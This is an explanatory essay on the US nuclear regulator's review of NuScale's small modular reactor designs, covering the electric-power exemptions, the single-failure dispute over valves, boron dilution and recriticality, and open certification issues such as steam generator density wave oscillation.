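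NuScale's alternative was what it called a highly reliable direct-current system. The staff had doubts about the batteries, a sealed lead-acid type that large US plants had not used for on-site power. Long periods of heat, frequent discharge or overcharging could suddenly shorten their life. NuScale answered with industry standards for monitoring and testing, and backup power for battery-room ventilation.

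The staff then compared the system with a Class 1E supply on design and quality requirements, how each component could fail, and overall reliability. NuScale calculated that its own system was more reliable than a Class 1E one. This may be partly because the system is simpler, feeding direct current straight to the equipment. NuScale cited operating data suggesting that such a system is about ten times as reliable without inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. The staff also checked whether the calculation allowed for a single cause disabling both batteries in a pair, and NuScale said that it did.

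This makes the relief smaller than it sounds. The module batteries sit in buildings that can withstand a severe earthquake, and NuScale applied to them many of the requirements for a safety-grade supply, though they don't have that legal status. Technical specifications are the licence conditions that state which equipment must be working before a reactor may run. None apply to the US600 power systems, so the licence does not limit how long a utility may run a module with a battery out of service. A commercial operator would have good reasons to fix the battery anyway, but the NRC would have less power to require it.

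### When all the power goes

A separate regulation, section 50.63, requires every plant to survive a station blackout, the loss of all alternating current from the grid and from on-site generators. Passive plants have to last 72 hours without that power. NuScale analysed a blackout in all twelve modules at once. It assumed that each module had been at full power for 100 days, so that decay heat was high, and that operators took no action.

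The turbine trips, the control rods fall and the chain reaction stops in quick succession. By the rule of thumb above, a module gives off about 5 megawatts of decay heat after one minute and about 2 after an hour. The decay heat removal system transfers this heat to the pool while the reactor vessel stays closed.

Over the following hours the water in the vessel cools and contracts, and its level can drop far enough to interrupt normal circulation. The staff paid particular attention to this period, before the ECCS valves open. They audited NuScale's detailed calculations twice and confirmed that the core stayed cool enough.

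Once the ECCS valves open, the cycle of steam and returning water cools the core. The module gives off roughly 1 megawatt of heat after one day and slightly less after three. The staff also considered whether the loss of boron from the returning water could restart the chain reaction, and found ample margin with every control rod in place. The result is much less favorable with one rod stuck, a case the next section covers.

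That analysis assumed that the batteries kept working. NuScale also ran a version in which direct current failed at the same time as everything else, and the result was again acceptable. NuScale left this version out of its application on the grounds that the blackout rule does not require it, but the staff still checked the assumptions, method and results.

The second version tests the exemption better because it is the only one with no electricity. It also puts more strain on the valves. When the batteries work, the ECCS valves stay shut until the protection system opens them, but without battery power every valve gets the signal to open immediately, while the reactor is still hot and at high pressure.

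### Five main valves and their controls

Margaret Doane, then the NRC's executive director for operations, described how the three vent valves and two recirculation valves of US600 work in a paper for the Commission: Doane (2019), in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion*. Each main valve has a small chamber of fluid that holds it closed. Pressure in the chamber keeps the main valve shut, and when the fluid drains out, the reactor's own pressure pushes the valve open. Three smaller valves control the chamber:

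- The trip valve drains the chamber into the containment. A solenoid, which is an electromagnetic coil, keeps it closed as long as direct current flows. When the current stops, it opens.
- The reset valve belongs to the same control system, which closes the main valve again by restoring pressure in the chamber.
- The inadvertent actuation block (IAB) valve sits on the drain path. It is normally open. If the trip valve opens while the reactor pressure is high, the IAB valve has to snap shut before the chamber drains.

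The IAB valve works by a spring and the difference in pressure between the reactor vessel and the containment, without a motor or signal. While the difference is large, the valve stays closed and the main valve cannot open. As the reactor cools and the difference shrinks, the spring opens the IAB valve, the chamber drains and the main valve opens. A loss of power therefore leads to emergency cooling, but only once the pressure is low enough.

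Without the delay, a loss of direct current at full power would open all five main valves at full operating pressure. The water in the vessel would start to boil as the pressure fell. Steam cools fuel much less well than water, so the fuel could overheat in the first moments, before the core's power had fallen far. Pressure in the containment would jump suddenly, and the containment would become the only thing holding the water the core needs.

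Redundancy normally helps a safety system, and it does help here when the valves need to open. It works the other way when they need to stay shut, because each additional valve is another one that might open early. Let p be the chance that one IAB valve fails to close when it should. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the five fails is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

How often a main valve opens early depends heavily on p. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a module loses its direct current once in ten years. If p is one in 1,000, a main valve opens early about once in 2,000 years per module, or once in 170 years at a plant with twelve. If p is one in 50, it happens about once in 100 years per module and once in nine years at the plant. The staff's 2017 condition covered the lifetime of a module, so a design could meet it even if a full plant had a fair chance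 of a main valve opening early.

A shared cause, such as a batch of springs with the same flaw, might also open several valves at once, which is a more severe accident than one valve opening alone.

### Can the blocking valve fail?

The single-failure criterion would normally determine how to treat such a valve, because it requires an accident analysis to include the most damaging failure of one active component. Since the batteries are not safety-grade, the analysis also assumes that direct current is lost at the start. Together, these requirements would have made NuScale consider a main valve opening at high pressure on top of whatever accident it was analysing.

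NuScale did not include that failure. It argued that the closing of the IAB valve was a passive function and so fell outside the criterion. The staff raised the issue in May 2017, two months after they accepted the application, and the two sides were still disputing it in early 2019.

The dispute comes from an old inconsistency in NRC policy. A 1977 staff paper defined an active failure as the failure of a component that has to move to do its job, which would include any valve that must close. Yet the same paper gave the failure of a simple check valve, a flap that lets water through in one direction, to move as an example of a passive failure. The staff had long experience with check valves and thought they rarely stuck.

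In 1994 the NRC partly reversed this for passive plants. Without pumps, there is less force to move a check valve, and operating experience had suggested that check valves were less reliable than people had thought. From then on, a check valve in a passive system counted as active unless its record justified treating it as passive.

NuScale took the matter to the Commission in a letter of 14 December 2018. It argued that the 1977 paper was the applicable policy and did not require reliability data, so it should be enough to compare the IAB valve's design and function with those of components already treated as passive. It also argued that the 1994 change was irrelevant because it concerned valves with little pressure behind them, while the IAB valve closes under a large pressure difference that makes it inherently reliable.

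In April 2019, Doane told the Commission that the staff disagreed on nearly every point. The valve had no operating history and only limited testing. It had to close quickly and seal completely, possibly while hot water containing boron was flashing to steam around it. The large pressure difference did not guarantee this, because the valve's internal mechanism opposes it. The staff asked the Commission to affirm that an analysis must include the worst single active failure unless there is high confidence that the failure is not credible.

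On 2 July 2019, the date given in the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers*, the Commission sided with NuScale on the outcome. It directed the staff to review the accident analyses without assuming that an IAB valve fails to close. More broadly, it told the staff to use risk-informed principles wherever strictly applying a rule like the single-failure criterion is not needed for reasonable assurance of public safety.

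There is a good case for the decision. The single-failure criterion is crude. It treats a failure as certain whether its real chance is one in ten or one in a million, and it ignores simultaneous failures of two components. The NRC had been considering alternatives since the early 2000s, and by 2019 its staff were working on guidance for reactors not cooled by water, under which a probabilistic assessment would make the criterion unnecessary. A valve opening early is also not a disaster in itself, and NuScale analysed the accidental opening of a single ECCS valve as a separate event.

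The staff's objection is still reasonable, because a risk-informed decision needs an estimate of the risk. In 1977 the estimate for a check valve came from years of use, but the estimate for the IAB valve had to come from analysis and a limited number of tests. The invented figures above show how much the result depends on p. The history of check valves is not encouraging, since the NRC first treated them as nearly certain to work and later found that it had been too optimistic.

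The decision also went further than the exemption from GDC 17. The argument for that exemption was that natural forces do the work of electricity. Unlike gravity, a new spring-loaded valve needs a test programme, because it can stick even if it needs no outside energy to close. Calling its closing "passive" confuses these two properties. The relief is also not among the seventeen exemptions listed in NuScale's certification rule, because the Commission left the requirement in place and changed how the staff applied it. No one therefore had to name a special circumstance or state the criterion's underlying purpose.

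The 2019 direction had less effect on later disputes than NuScale hoped. During the 2020 argument over boron, NRC staff asked for analyses that gave no credit to operators or to the plant's normal system for adding water. NuScale supplied them and said the results were acceptable. In a letter of 28 May, NuScale Power (2020) complained mildly that the direction "would seem to have resolved this issue" and that an opportunity to use a risk-informed approach had been lost. The staff's caution is easy to defend because of what their own analysis of boron later found.

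### The same exemption in the US460 review

NuScale asked for the same relief from GDC 17 and 18 for the larger US460 module, again arguing that no safety function relies on electricity. The NRC staff reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by a different route. Their chapter on the subject, *Electric Power*, has the same title as the 2020 one.

The staff again found that neither the grid nor the plant's alternating current is necessary for shutting the reactor down or dealing with an accident. Their view of the direct-current supply, which NuScale now called the augmented DC power system, changed. In 2020 they had found that equipment important to safety needed no on-site or off-site power system to work. In 2025 they wrote that the direct-current system itself "performs an important to safety function", because it helps keep the fuel within its design limits. They still did not classify it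 as safety-related. They accepted it because of its added quality requirements and its availability controls, which are rules for keeping the system in service.

The valves are the likely explanation. If direct current holds the emergency valves shut, it protects the fuel from an early opening, so the supply contributes to safety even if the core can be cooled without it. This is the same gap in the 2017 test, since a NuScale core can be cooled without electricity but losing electricity can still leave it in a worse position than before.

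An earlier draft of the chapter, also headed NRC's *Electric Power*, shows that the staff's reasoning changed during the review. The staff prepared it for discussion with the ACRS and marked it as not an official position. In it, they cited the Commission's 2019 direction as authority for accepting the direct-current system and repeated the 2020 finding that on-site power was not needed for equipment important to safety. The corresponding passage in the final chapter omits both and instead contains the statement about the important-to-safety function.

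The final text is not entirely consistent about the role of electric power in keeping fuel within its design limits during expected mishaps, which is the first function that GDC 17 requires of a plant's electrical supplies. The staff say in one passage that the direct-current system has a role in protecting those limits. In their finding that the exemption would pose no undue risk, they say that the design does not rely on electric power to stay within them. Both can be true only if "rely" is meant narrowly, so that the system contributes to protection but the formal safety case does not depend on it.

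The US600 exemption rested on the argument that the function was not needed. The US460 argument, at least for direct current, is closer to a claim that a good supply without the safety-grade label meets the purpose another way. A reviewer who accepts the US460 argument, unlike the US600 one, has to keep checking that the batteries are well made and in service, which is what the availability controls are for.

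The legal result is also weaker for US460. The Commission wrote the US600 exemptions into the certification rule, so a utility that uses that design gets them with it. US460 has only a staff approval. The staff approved the exemption outright in the draft chapter, but in the final chapter they said that it "could be issued" to a utility that applies for a licence and supports its request. A utility that changes the design in a way that affects the reasons for the exemption has to justify the exemption again.

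## Boron dilution and the return to power

The chain reaction in a shut-down NuScale core can restart for two separate reasons. First, if a control rod sticks outside the core near the end of a fuel cycle, the core can return to low power as it cools. NuScale could not rule this out, so the NRC exempted it from part of GDC 27. Second, passive cooling leaves some of the module's water with very little boron, and a disturbance could later push that water into the core. This second problem, boron dilution, became the main technical dispute of 2020, and the NRC staff and the ACRS still disagreed about it after the staff had approved the design.

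### A stuck rod at the end of the fuel cycle

Control rods and dissolved boron both absorb neutrons. Fresh fuel is very reactive, so operators start each fuel cycle with plenty of boron in the coolant and reduce it as the fuel burns up, until hardly any is left. After a shutdown near the end of the cycle, two changes push the core back towards criticality, the state in which the chain reaction sustains itself. The water cools, which makes it better at slowing neutrons to the speeds at which they cause fission, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, decays over a day or two. If one rod has also failed to drop, the others may not be enough to keep the reactor shut down.

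GDC 27 requires the rods, together with the neutron absorber that emergency cooling adds, to control the reaction in an accident with margin for a stuck rod. Large plants pump in borated water, but the US600 emergency cooling system adds none. The module's chemical and volume control system (CVCS) can add boron, but it is not safety-related, so the accident analysis does not rely on it. A stuck rod also removes a larger share of a small core's shutdown capacity. NuScale's core has 16 control rod assemblies, while the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor, has 53.

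NuScale's *Resolution of Chapter 15 Phase 2 Open Items* (2020), slides for a March ACRS meeting, describes a worst case with the least boron, the coldest pool and the strongest cooling. NuScale applied a further factor of two to the power when it checked the fuel's margin. In this case, the core could not restart until it had cooled below 200°F, about 40 hours after shutdown at the earliest. Its power then settled at 1 to 2 percent of full power, or roughly 2 to 3 megawatts. The passive systems would already have removed more heat than that, since decay heat alone is about 5 megawatts one minute after shutdown. With the pool at 140°F, the core would not restart at all.

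The ACRS accepted the exemption and, in its final letter on the design, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), called the risk negligible. The rod would have to stay stuck for a day or more while the boron is low, the core is cold and the xenon is gone. Operators would have time to free the rod, add boron or flood the containment with borated pool water. Some members thought NuScale should have strengthened the design instead, but all agreed that the exemption should not become a precedent.

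The exemption also came with a stricter rule about the fuel. NuScale had calculated the dose to the public assuming the fuel stays intact, and it had never analysed a return to power with failed fuel. According to the NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, NuScale therefore adopted a substitute criterion, PDC 27, that prohibits fuel failure in design-basis accidents. PDC 27 also requires the rods to hold a cold core shut down when all are inserted.

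NuScale made a reasonable trade. It gave up a shutdown margin and showed, with pessimistic inputs, that the resulting return to power is small and slow and that operators can correct it. Boron dilution was harder to judge because for a long time nobody had worked out its consequences.

### How passive cooling moves the boron

Boric acid mostly stays in the liquid when water boils. At full power this doesn't matter, because hot water flows over the top of the riser, the central channel above the core, and down the gap outside it, which engineers call the downcomer. The whole loop stays mixed. If the water level falls below the top of the riser, the loop breaks, and cooling continues by boiling and condensing:

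1. The core boils the water around it, and the steam rises, leaving its boron behind.
2. The steam condenses on a cold surface. Before the ECCS valves open, this is the outside of the steam generator tubes. Afterwards it is mainly the containment wall.
3. The condensate, which is nearly pure water, collects in the downcomer and, once the valves are open, at the bottom of the containment.
4. Water from these places flows slowly into the core to replace what has boiled away. It brings its remaining boron with it, and that boron stays in the core when the water boils again.

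Boron therefore moves in one direction, from the surrounding water into the core and riser. A simple balance gives an idea of the speed. Let M be the mass of water outside the core and riser, c its boron concentration and W the rate at which the core boils water. Condensate comes in without boron, and water leaves for the core at concentration c, so

$$M \frac{dc}{dt} = -W c \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(t) = c_0\, e^{-Wt/M}$$

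The numbers in this example are invented. A module holds 40 tonnes of water, 10 in the core and riser and 30 elsewhere. All of it starts at 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of boron, so the module contains 40 kilograms of boron. Decay heat of about 1.9 megawatts boils 3 tonnes of water an hour. The example keeps this rate constant, although in reality it would fall.

| Hours of boiling | Boron outside the core (ppm) | Boron in the core and riser (ppm) |
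|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 610 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 370 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 140 | 3,600 |

Suppose this core needs 600 ppm of boron to stay shut down with all its rods in. As long as water trickles in and mixes, the core has several times the boron it needs and is safer than when it started. But if something replaced the core's water with outside water after ten hours, the concentration in the core would drop from 2,900 ppm to 370 ppm and the chain reaction would restart, even though the module would still contain all 40 kilograms of boron. The danger depends on how fast the outside water arrives and how well it mixes, and the experts disagreed mostly about those two things.

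The hazard is also greatest early in the fuel cycle, when a cold core needs boron to stay subcritical even with every rod inserted. Late in the cycle, when the stuck-rod problem is greatest, a core with every rod inserted no longer needs boron, and there is little left in the coolant to move.

### A late discovery

In 2018 the NRC questioned a report in which NuScale Power had written that "no credible mechanism for recriticality due to boron dilution exists". NRC reviewers pointed out that cool, diluted water from the containment could enter the vessel through the recirculation valves. NuScale answered that September, then replaced its answer twice in 2019. In the final version, it concluded that the boron concentration in the core would stay above its starting value for 72 hours.

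That analysis focused on the core and on the period after the ECCS valves open. By 11 February 2020 the staff had a draft safety evaluation with no open items. That month, ACRS members asked about the diluted water collecting in the downcomer. NuScale opened an internal report on the problem on 27 February, more than three years after applying for certification.

Shanlai Lu, an NRC reactor systems reviewer, traced the omission to a phenomenon identification and ranking table, which engineers draw up early in a project to decide which physical processes to test and model. In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, Lu (2020) argued that the gap in the table had carried over into the classification of accidents, the PRA and the core design. His supervisor later agreed that NuScale had identified the mechanisms late but thought it had since analysed them properly.

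The hazard came from the same cycle of boiling and condensing that had justified doing without pumps and safety-grade power. The staff's method for judging whether the plant needed electricity treated cooling the core and stopping the chain reaction as separate functions. But early in a fuel cycle, the control rods need boron to help stop the reaction, and the cooling process moves the boron around. Reviewers who assess each function separately can easily miss that kind of interaction. An independent committee noticed it only after NuScale and the staff both thought they had nearly finished.

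### Holes in the riser

At the March meeting, NuScale was still telling the ACRS that boron redistribution was not a safety concern. It said that, by a realistic calculation, the boron concentration in the core would be two to three times its initial level after 72 hours and would stay above the initial level for at least a week. It concluded that a safety-grade boron system, active or passive, "does not make the design safer".

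In April NuScale told the committee that a small loss-of-coolant accident was probably the worst case and that the company would change the signals that open the ECCS valves. According to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*, committee member Jose March-Leuba objected at an April meeting that the modified design needed ten valves to work without fail, which he called "10 single failure points".

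The design NuScale presented in June had two changes. Holes in the side of the riser let borated water flow into the downcomer after the water level drops below the top of the riser, which keeps the water in the two mixed. New ECCS setpoints were meant to open the valves before the level also fell below the holes.

On 1 June, the ACRS wrote in *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020) that it could not reach a final conclusion on the safety of the design until NuScale had resolved the problem. It also questioned the PRA, in which NuScale had put the core damage frequency at 3 in 10 billion per module per year, more than 300,000 times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The PRA contained no boron dilution accidents, and the committee wrote that NuScale could not yet substantiate such large margins. A month later, the staff replied in the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020) that they would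 make sure the PRA reflected whatever solution NuScale adopted.

NuScale told Greentech Media that the problem came from "an extremely conservative analysis" and did not reflect the conditions the company expected. That may be true of the accident's frequency, but it did little to address the PRA's omission of the accident.

The design changes fixed the part of the problem they were aimed at. At a July ACRS meeting on NuScale Power's design, a member said that they "certainly address" dilution while the decay heat removal system is cooling the module, but that the concern now was the downcomer after the ECCS valves open. The water level then falls below the holes, so they no longer have any effect. Lu and NuScale agreed on this. NuScale had told the NRC that neither the holes nor the setpoints required a change to its analysis of boron after ECCS opening.

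### Getting back to normal

Operators of a NuScale module don't have to do anything for 72 hours after an accident, but eventually they have to refill the vessel and restore normal circulation. At the ACRS meeting on 3 June, members asked what would happen if operators did this while the downcomer was full of diluted water. Lu and several colleagues then made rough calculations for the three obvious ways of adding water. They assumed that a CVCS pipe had broken and that operators started the injection one hour after the ECCS valves opened.

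| Where the water goes in | Why diluted water could surge into the core | Lu's preliminary result |
|---|---|---|
| Spray into the pressurizer | The cold spray condenses steam at the top of the vessel, the pressure drops, and water rises from below | Diluted water fills the core in under 60 seconds, adding about 21 dollars of reactivity |
| Bottom of the containment, at 100 gallons a minute | The rising level pushes diluted water into the core ahead of the borated water | Diluted water fills the core in about 15 minutes, adding 21 dollars |
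| Riser, through the CVCS | The cold water collapses steam bubbles above the core, and water from below takes their place | A surge and strong oscillations, with a possible return to power; no amount given |

Reactivity measures how far a core is from a steady chain reaction, and engineers count it in dollars. Some neutrons come out seconds after a fission, and in a normal reactor they set how fast power changes. At one dollar above criticality, the chain reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons. The core is then prompt critical, and its power can multiply in a fraction of a second until the fuel heats up enough to stop the rise. Part of Lu's 21 dollars would only bring the shut-down core up to criticality, and the rest would not be added all at once. A 15-minute ramp also gives the core much more time to limit its own power than a 60-second one. Even so, 21 dollars is very large,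 and Lu expected the fuel to fail.

Lu put the resulting core damage frequency between 0.33E-4 and 0.33E-6 per year, or between once in 30,000 years and once in 3 million. He multiplied three numbers. The ECCS opens at least once in 1,000 years, the coolant contains enough boron to cause the problem for a third of the fuel cycle, and operators wrongly start an injection between one time in 100 and one in 1,000. With the more pessimistic operator, that gives

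$$10^{-3} \times 0.33 \times 10^{-2} = 0.33 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is ten times lower than the top of his range. Reaching 0.33E-4 would require the ECCS to open about once a century. Lu said once in 1,000 years was a minimum, because fairly ordinary mishaps can also open the valves, but he gave no higher figure. His estimate also assumes every such error destroys the core, so it makes no allowance for good mixing or a slow surge.

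Lu's whole range is below the NRC's benchmark for core damage, so his case did not depend on the plant exceeding it. The comparison with NuScale's own estimate is more damaging, because that estimate was about 1,000 times lower than the bottom of his range and 100,000 times lower than the top. If a burst of power also broke the containment, the upper part of his range would exceed the NRC's benchmark of one large release in a million years.

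Lu refused to concur with the parts of the safety evaluation that covered these accidents. Under the NRC's non-concurrence procedure, an employee can formally record a disagreement with a draft decision, and a manager has to answer it. Lu thought more design changes were necessary and suggested a passive system to add boron, which he believed NuScale could fit into the existing schedule.

### What counts as an operator error

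The supervisor responded in the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, agreeing that the downcomer and the space below the core become diluted during long ECCS operation and that the original PRA had ignored boron dilution, but rejecting nearly everything else.

The supervisor's main reply was that Chapter 15, the part of the safety analysis that covers design-basis accidents, does not cover operator errors that require several deliberate actions. After an accident, the CVCS and the containment flooding system shut themselves off, and operators need several deliberate steps to restart either one. Future procedures would not tell operators to inject water when that was unsafe, so injecting it then would be an error. Such an error is also outside PDC 27, whose ban on a return to power with all rods in applies only during a design-basis event, and should be considered in the PRA instead.

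This follows normal practice, since Chapter 15 can't cover every mistake an operator could make. But the argument is weak because no procedures existed. An injection is an error only if operators have a safer alternative, and nobody had yet shown how to return from passive cooling to normal operation without the surge. Lu also saw an inconsistency in NuScale's position. When the NRC examined small leaks, the company had proposed that operators could use the CVCS to restore boron, yet it left future procedures to address the harm the same system could cause.

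The supervisor denied that the staff had relied on the CVCS for leaks, since they had made NuScale repeat the analysis without it. NuScale found that the riser holes would stay covered until the ECCS valves opened. The staff's own check found one case where the holes would be uncovered earlier, with a pool at 65°F, a break of a particular size and the least favourable valve tolerances. The staff accepted this case because the core would stay shut down if every control rod inserted. In effect, they set aside the stuck-rod assumption to support the exemption from GDC 33, the rule on replacing leaked coolant. This was probably sensible because the combination is improbable, but it means that one exemption relied on relaxing the assumption behind another.

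On the PRA, the supervisor cited an independent evaluation by the NRC's research office. Its hand calculations found that injecting water into the riser could, in principle, make the core prompt critical, but only after four things had gone wrong:

- Coolant leaks from a small break.
- The control rods fail to drop, and operators cannot insert them another way.
- The ECCS valves fail to open, yet operators still manage to depressurize the vessel.
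- Operators then inject water into the riser much faster than the normal 22 gallons a minute.

The staff judged this accident highly unlikely, even compared with NuScale's very low core damage frequency. It differs from Lu's accident, in which the valves open as designed, the rods are in, and an operator then makes a single error. For Lu's case, the staff answered that even partly inserted rods would "probably be enough to preclude prompt criticality". Lu believed that the downcomer water could contain too little boron to keep the core shut down even with all rods in. Both the research office and Lu relied largely on hand calculations, and neither had tested the surge itself.

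They also disagreed about what would happen if operators left a module alone. NuScale assumed that boiling keeps the core and the water above it mixed. Lu calculated that if 95 percent of the borated water returned to the core from the riser, the core would become critical after about 9 hours with one rod stuck and about 20 hours with every rod in. The supervisor cited VEERA, a Finnish test rig where boron was well mixed wherever the water was boiling, and bubble measurements from NuScale's own test facility. Lu had already objected in his report that VEERA had a 12-foot fuel bundle under about 4 inches of water, while NuScale has a 6-foot core under 10 feet. The supervisor thought those dimensions did not matter because NuScale had used the rig only to show that boiling water mixes.

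A little boron escapes with the steam, and the loss adds up over days. Lu argued that NuScale's formula for this loss came from German tests with a flow nearly 100 times higher and gave half the loss seen in two other sets of data. Staff calculations with other formulas predicted a return to power within 72 hours. The supervisor answered that those two data sets represented a theoretical maximum that a cool module would not approach, and that NuScale had added an allowance for uncertainty.

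The supervisor had the better evidence on mixing and volatility, where there were experiments to compare. Lu's strongest point was about recovery, because NuScale had not analysed it and the staff had only rough estimates.

### The advisers' last word

The ACRS recommended on 29 July that the NRC approve the design, finding reasonable assurance that utilities could build and operate the plant safely. On boron, it sided with neither the staff nor Lu. The boron concentration of water in the downcomer could fall below the critical level within a few hours of ECCS opening, and recovery actions could then send that water into the core and possibly damage the fuel. The committee wanted a stronger technical basis for a safe recovery strategy than NuScale had provided. It also noted that operators cannot measure how boron is distributed in the module.

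The staff thought NuScale did not need to add boron dilution to the PRA, because it would not lead to core damage. The ACRS did not completely agree and called boron dilution the most important omission from that part of the application. In its PRA, NuScale had identified two operator actions as important to safety, injecting water through the CVCS and flooding the containment. These actions can save the core if the ECCS fails, but they could push diluted water into the core if the ECCS works. An operator would have to tell which situation the module was in using instruments that do not show where the boron is.

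World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020) reported in late August that the staff had agreed to issue the final safety evaluation. In October, a month after the staff approved the design, March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, listed three scenarios that he believed NuScale had not fully analysed:

- Water added to the containment restarts the core at low power. The bubbles raise the level until water spills over the top of the riser, the normal loop starts up again, and it sweeps in more diluted water.
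- The core stays shut down at first because the water mixes well. Natural circulation returns later, when the level is high enough, and carries in diluted water that has collected above the recirculation valves.
- Operators inject borated water only into the riser. Diluted water stays among the steam generator tubes, where mixing is difficult, until the loop restarts.

In each of them the danger comes late, when operators have nearly refilled the vessel and circulation resumes. March-Leuba accepted that the analysis could wait until the rest of the plant was designed, but no later than the combined licence. On 4 November the ACRS (2020) told the staff that it disagreed with their response to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron, and that it would return to the subject when a utility applied to build a NuScale plant.

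### What the final rule settled

The certification rule that took effect in 2023 approved the US600 design. It left three issues unresolved, concerning shielding, gas monitoring and the steam generators, but boron dilution was not one of them. The rule relied on the staff's safety evaluation, which concluded that the core stays shut down for 72 hours if operators leave it alone, that a harmful injection would be an operator error outside the design-basis analysis, and that accidents starting with such an error are too rare to affect the result.

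The rule does not settle how operators should recover a module. The supervisor explained that the staff made no finding on NuScale's draft operating guidelines and gave them no finality. NuScale added statements to its application that recovery must account for boron dilution and preserve the shutdown margin. A utility will have to write the procedures, and it can request a departure from the certified design if it decides that a hardware change would simplify them.

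That division is reasonable in principle, since procedures depend on equipment that NuScale had not yet designed. But certification makes the reactor hard to change, so if no good procedure exists, the utility that discovers this will also have to solve the problem. The claim that a NuScale plant needs no operator action holds only for the first 72 hours. After that, safety depends partly on six people not adding water to a reactor in the wrong way, and operators at other plants have long learned to add water.

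### Boron in the larger module

NuScale changed its boron control for US460 by putting holes at several heights in the riser, as it described in documents for the staff's review in 2023. The lower holes have a total area of about 7 square inches, the same as a 3-inch pipe, and the upper ones have 12 square inches at each height. Holes at different heights can keep the coolant mixing over a wider range of water levels than the single set in US600.

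The larger module also has a feature called ECCS supplemental boron (ESB), which stores solid boron inside the containment. Condensed steam dissolves the boron and carries it back through the recirculation valves towards the core. This directly addresses the cause of the dilution. The staff approved US460 with this feature in the design.

ESB is a passive system for adding boron, the type of device Lu had proposed in July 2020, four months after NuScale told the ACRS that one would not make the design safer. ESB shows that the hazard had a passive remedy, which NuScale could probably have included in US600 if its engineers had ranked boron dilution as important before they fixed the design. It does not confirm Lu's estimates of core damage, and NuScale may have had other reasons to add it, since a more powerful core is harder to keep shut down.

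## What the approval left open and what the redesign reopened

The NRC staff accepted NuScale's analysis of boron dilution and left the recovery procedures to a future utility. The staff lacked the information to reach a conclusion on three other matters, and the Commission certified US600 in 2023 without settling them. NuScale's redesign for the larger US460 module then reopened several of the staff's findings.

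### Certifying a design with gaps

When the Commission certifies a design, most of its safety findings become resolved, and opponents of a plant that uses the design have no automatic right to contest them in the licensing hearing. The NRC can keep an issue open by naming it in the certification rule. It named three in Appendix G and required any utility that wants to build a US600 plant to supply the missing design information, which the staff will review and opponents can challenge.

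The NRC justified all three omissions in much the same way, saying that each issue was narrow and that a utility could close it later without a demonstrable effect on safety or on the standard design. This test measures how far a fix would spread through the plant, not how much harm the problem could do, so an issue that threatens core cooling can still qualify. The ACRS had recommended in July 2020 that the NRC certify the design on these terms.

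Utilities also have plenty of ordinary work left to finish. For example, in *Auxiliary Systems*, a chapter of the NRC's US460 safety evaluation, the staff accepted a spent fuel pool for 600 fuel assemblies without a design for the racks that will hold them. The utility has to design the racks and show that the stored fuel cannot start a chain reaction. The three US600 issues are more serious because NuScale had submitted a design for each and the staff could not confirm that it was adequate.

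### Shielding walls and gas monitoring

A radiation shield wall separates each module's bay from a gallery in the reactor building. Steam lines, feedwater lines and ventilation ducts pass through it, but NuScale calculated the doses in the gallery as if the wall were solid. The NRC therefore could not confirm that workers' doses would stay within the limits NuScale had set for each area, or that equipment there could withstand the radiation. A utility can probably fix this with more shielding around the openings.

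The gas monitoring problem arises only after an accident that damages the core, when operators would send gas from the containment through a loop of pipe outside it to check for a combustible mixture. NuScale had not shown how much radioactive gas might leak from the loop, or how that would affect doses in the control room and off the site. Operators might also be unable to shut the loop off, which could leave a path for radioactive gas to escape the containment. The isolation valve can only be closed by hand, at the valve itself, and nobody had calculated how much radiation a person standing there would receive. The ACRS also doubted that the loop would draw a representative sample.

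### Density wave oscillation

The steam generators were the hardest of the three. In operating pressurized water reactors, hot coolant flows inside the steam generator tubes and steam forms outside them. NuScale reversed this, so water enters the bottom of each long coiled tube, boils on the way up and leaves as steam.

Boiling inside a tube can make the flow unstable. Suppose slightly more water than usual enters one tube. It forms a denser stretch of mixture, which takes some time to travel up the tube and raises the pressure drop in the upper part when it gets there. All the tubes share the same chambers at both ends, so the total pressure drop across one tube can hardly change. The drop at the inlet therefore shrinks, and less water enters. That smaller inflow forms a lighter stretch, and when it reaches the top, the inflow rises again. Engineers call this a density wave oscillation.

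A simplified model shows when the swings die out. Let δw be a small change in the flow entering the tube, τ the travel time, K the sensitivity of the inlet pressure drop to the flow, and G the sensitivity of the drop near the top to the flow that entered τ earlier. If the total stays fixed,

$$K\,\delta w(t) + G\,\delta w(t-\tau) = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta w(t) = -\frac{G}{K}\,\delta w(t-\tau)$$

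Each pass reverses the disturbance and multiplies it by G/K. With an invented ratio of 0.7, a 10 percent disturbance shrinks to 7 percent, then 5, and soon disappears. With a ratio of 1.1, it doubles in about seven passes. A real tube is more complicated, but the remedy is still to raise K by narrowing the inlet. NuScale put a flow restrictor, a small fitting with a hole through it, at the entrance of every tube.

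NuScale's claims for the restrictor weakened as the review went on. In the October 2018 revision of its application, NuScale wrote that the restrictor "precludes density wave oscillations". In August 2019 it wrote that the restrictors reduced oscillations "to acceptable limits", and by June 2020 it claimed only that they reduced "the potential for" oscillations. A designer who has ruled out oscillation does not have to show that the tubes can survive it. Once NuScale admitted that oscillation could happen, it needed a method for calculating the flows, temperatures and forces, including when the flow in a tube briefly runs backwards.

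NuScale had no validated method. It had written that NRELAP5, its computer program for simulating flow and heat in the module, was validated for these oscillations, but the section it cited contained no such validation. The staff had relied on the earlier wording in their evaluation and noticed the gaps only after an advanced draft. By then the ACRS had taken up the subject, and the NRC's index of its letters includes one on the steam generators dated 24 March 2020. In its June 2020 revision, NuScale corrected the text and left the method to the utility.

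NuScale had tested several restrictor concepts, but only with water flowing forwards and without oscillation. Such tests can show how much a restrictor slows the flow, but not whether it stays intact when the flow repeatedly surges and reverses, which loads the part in both directions and wears it.

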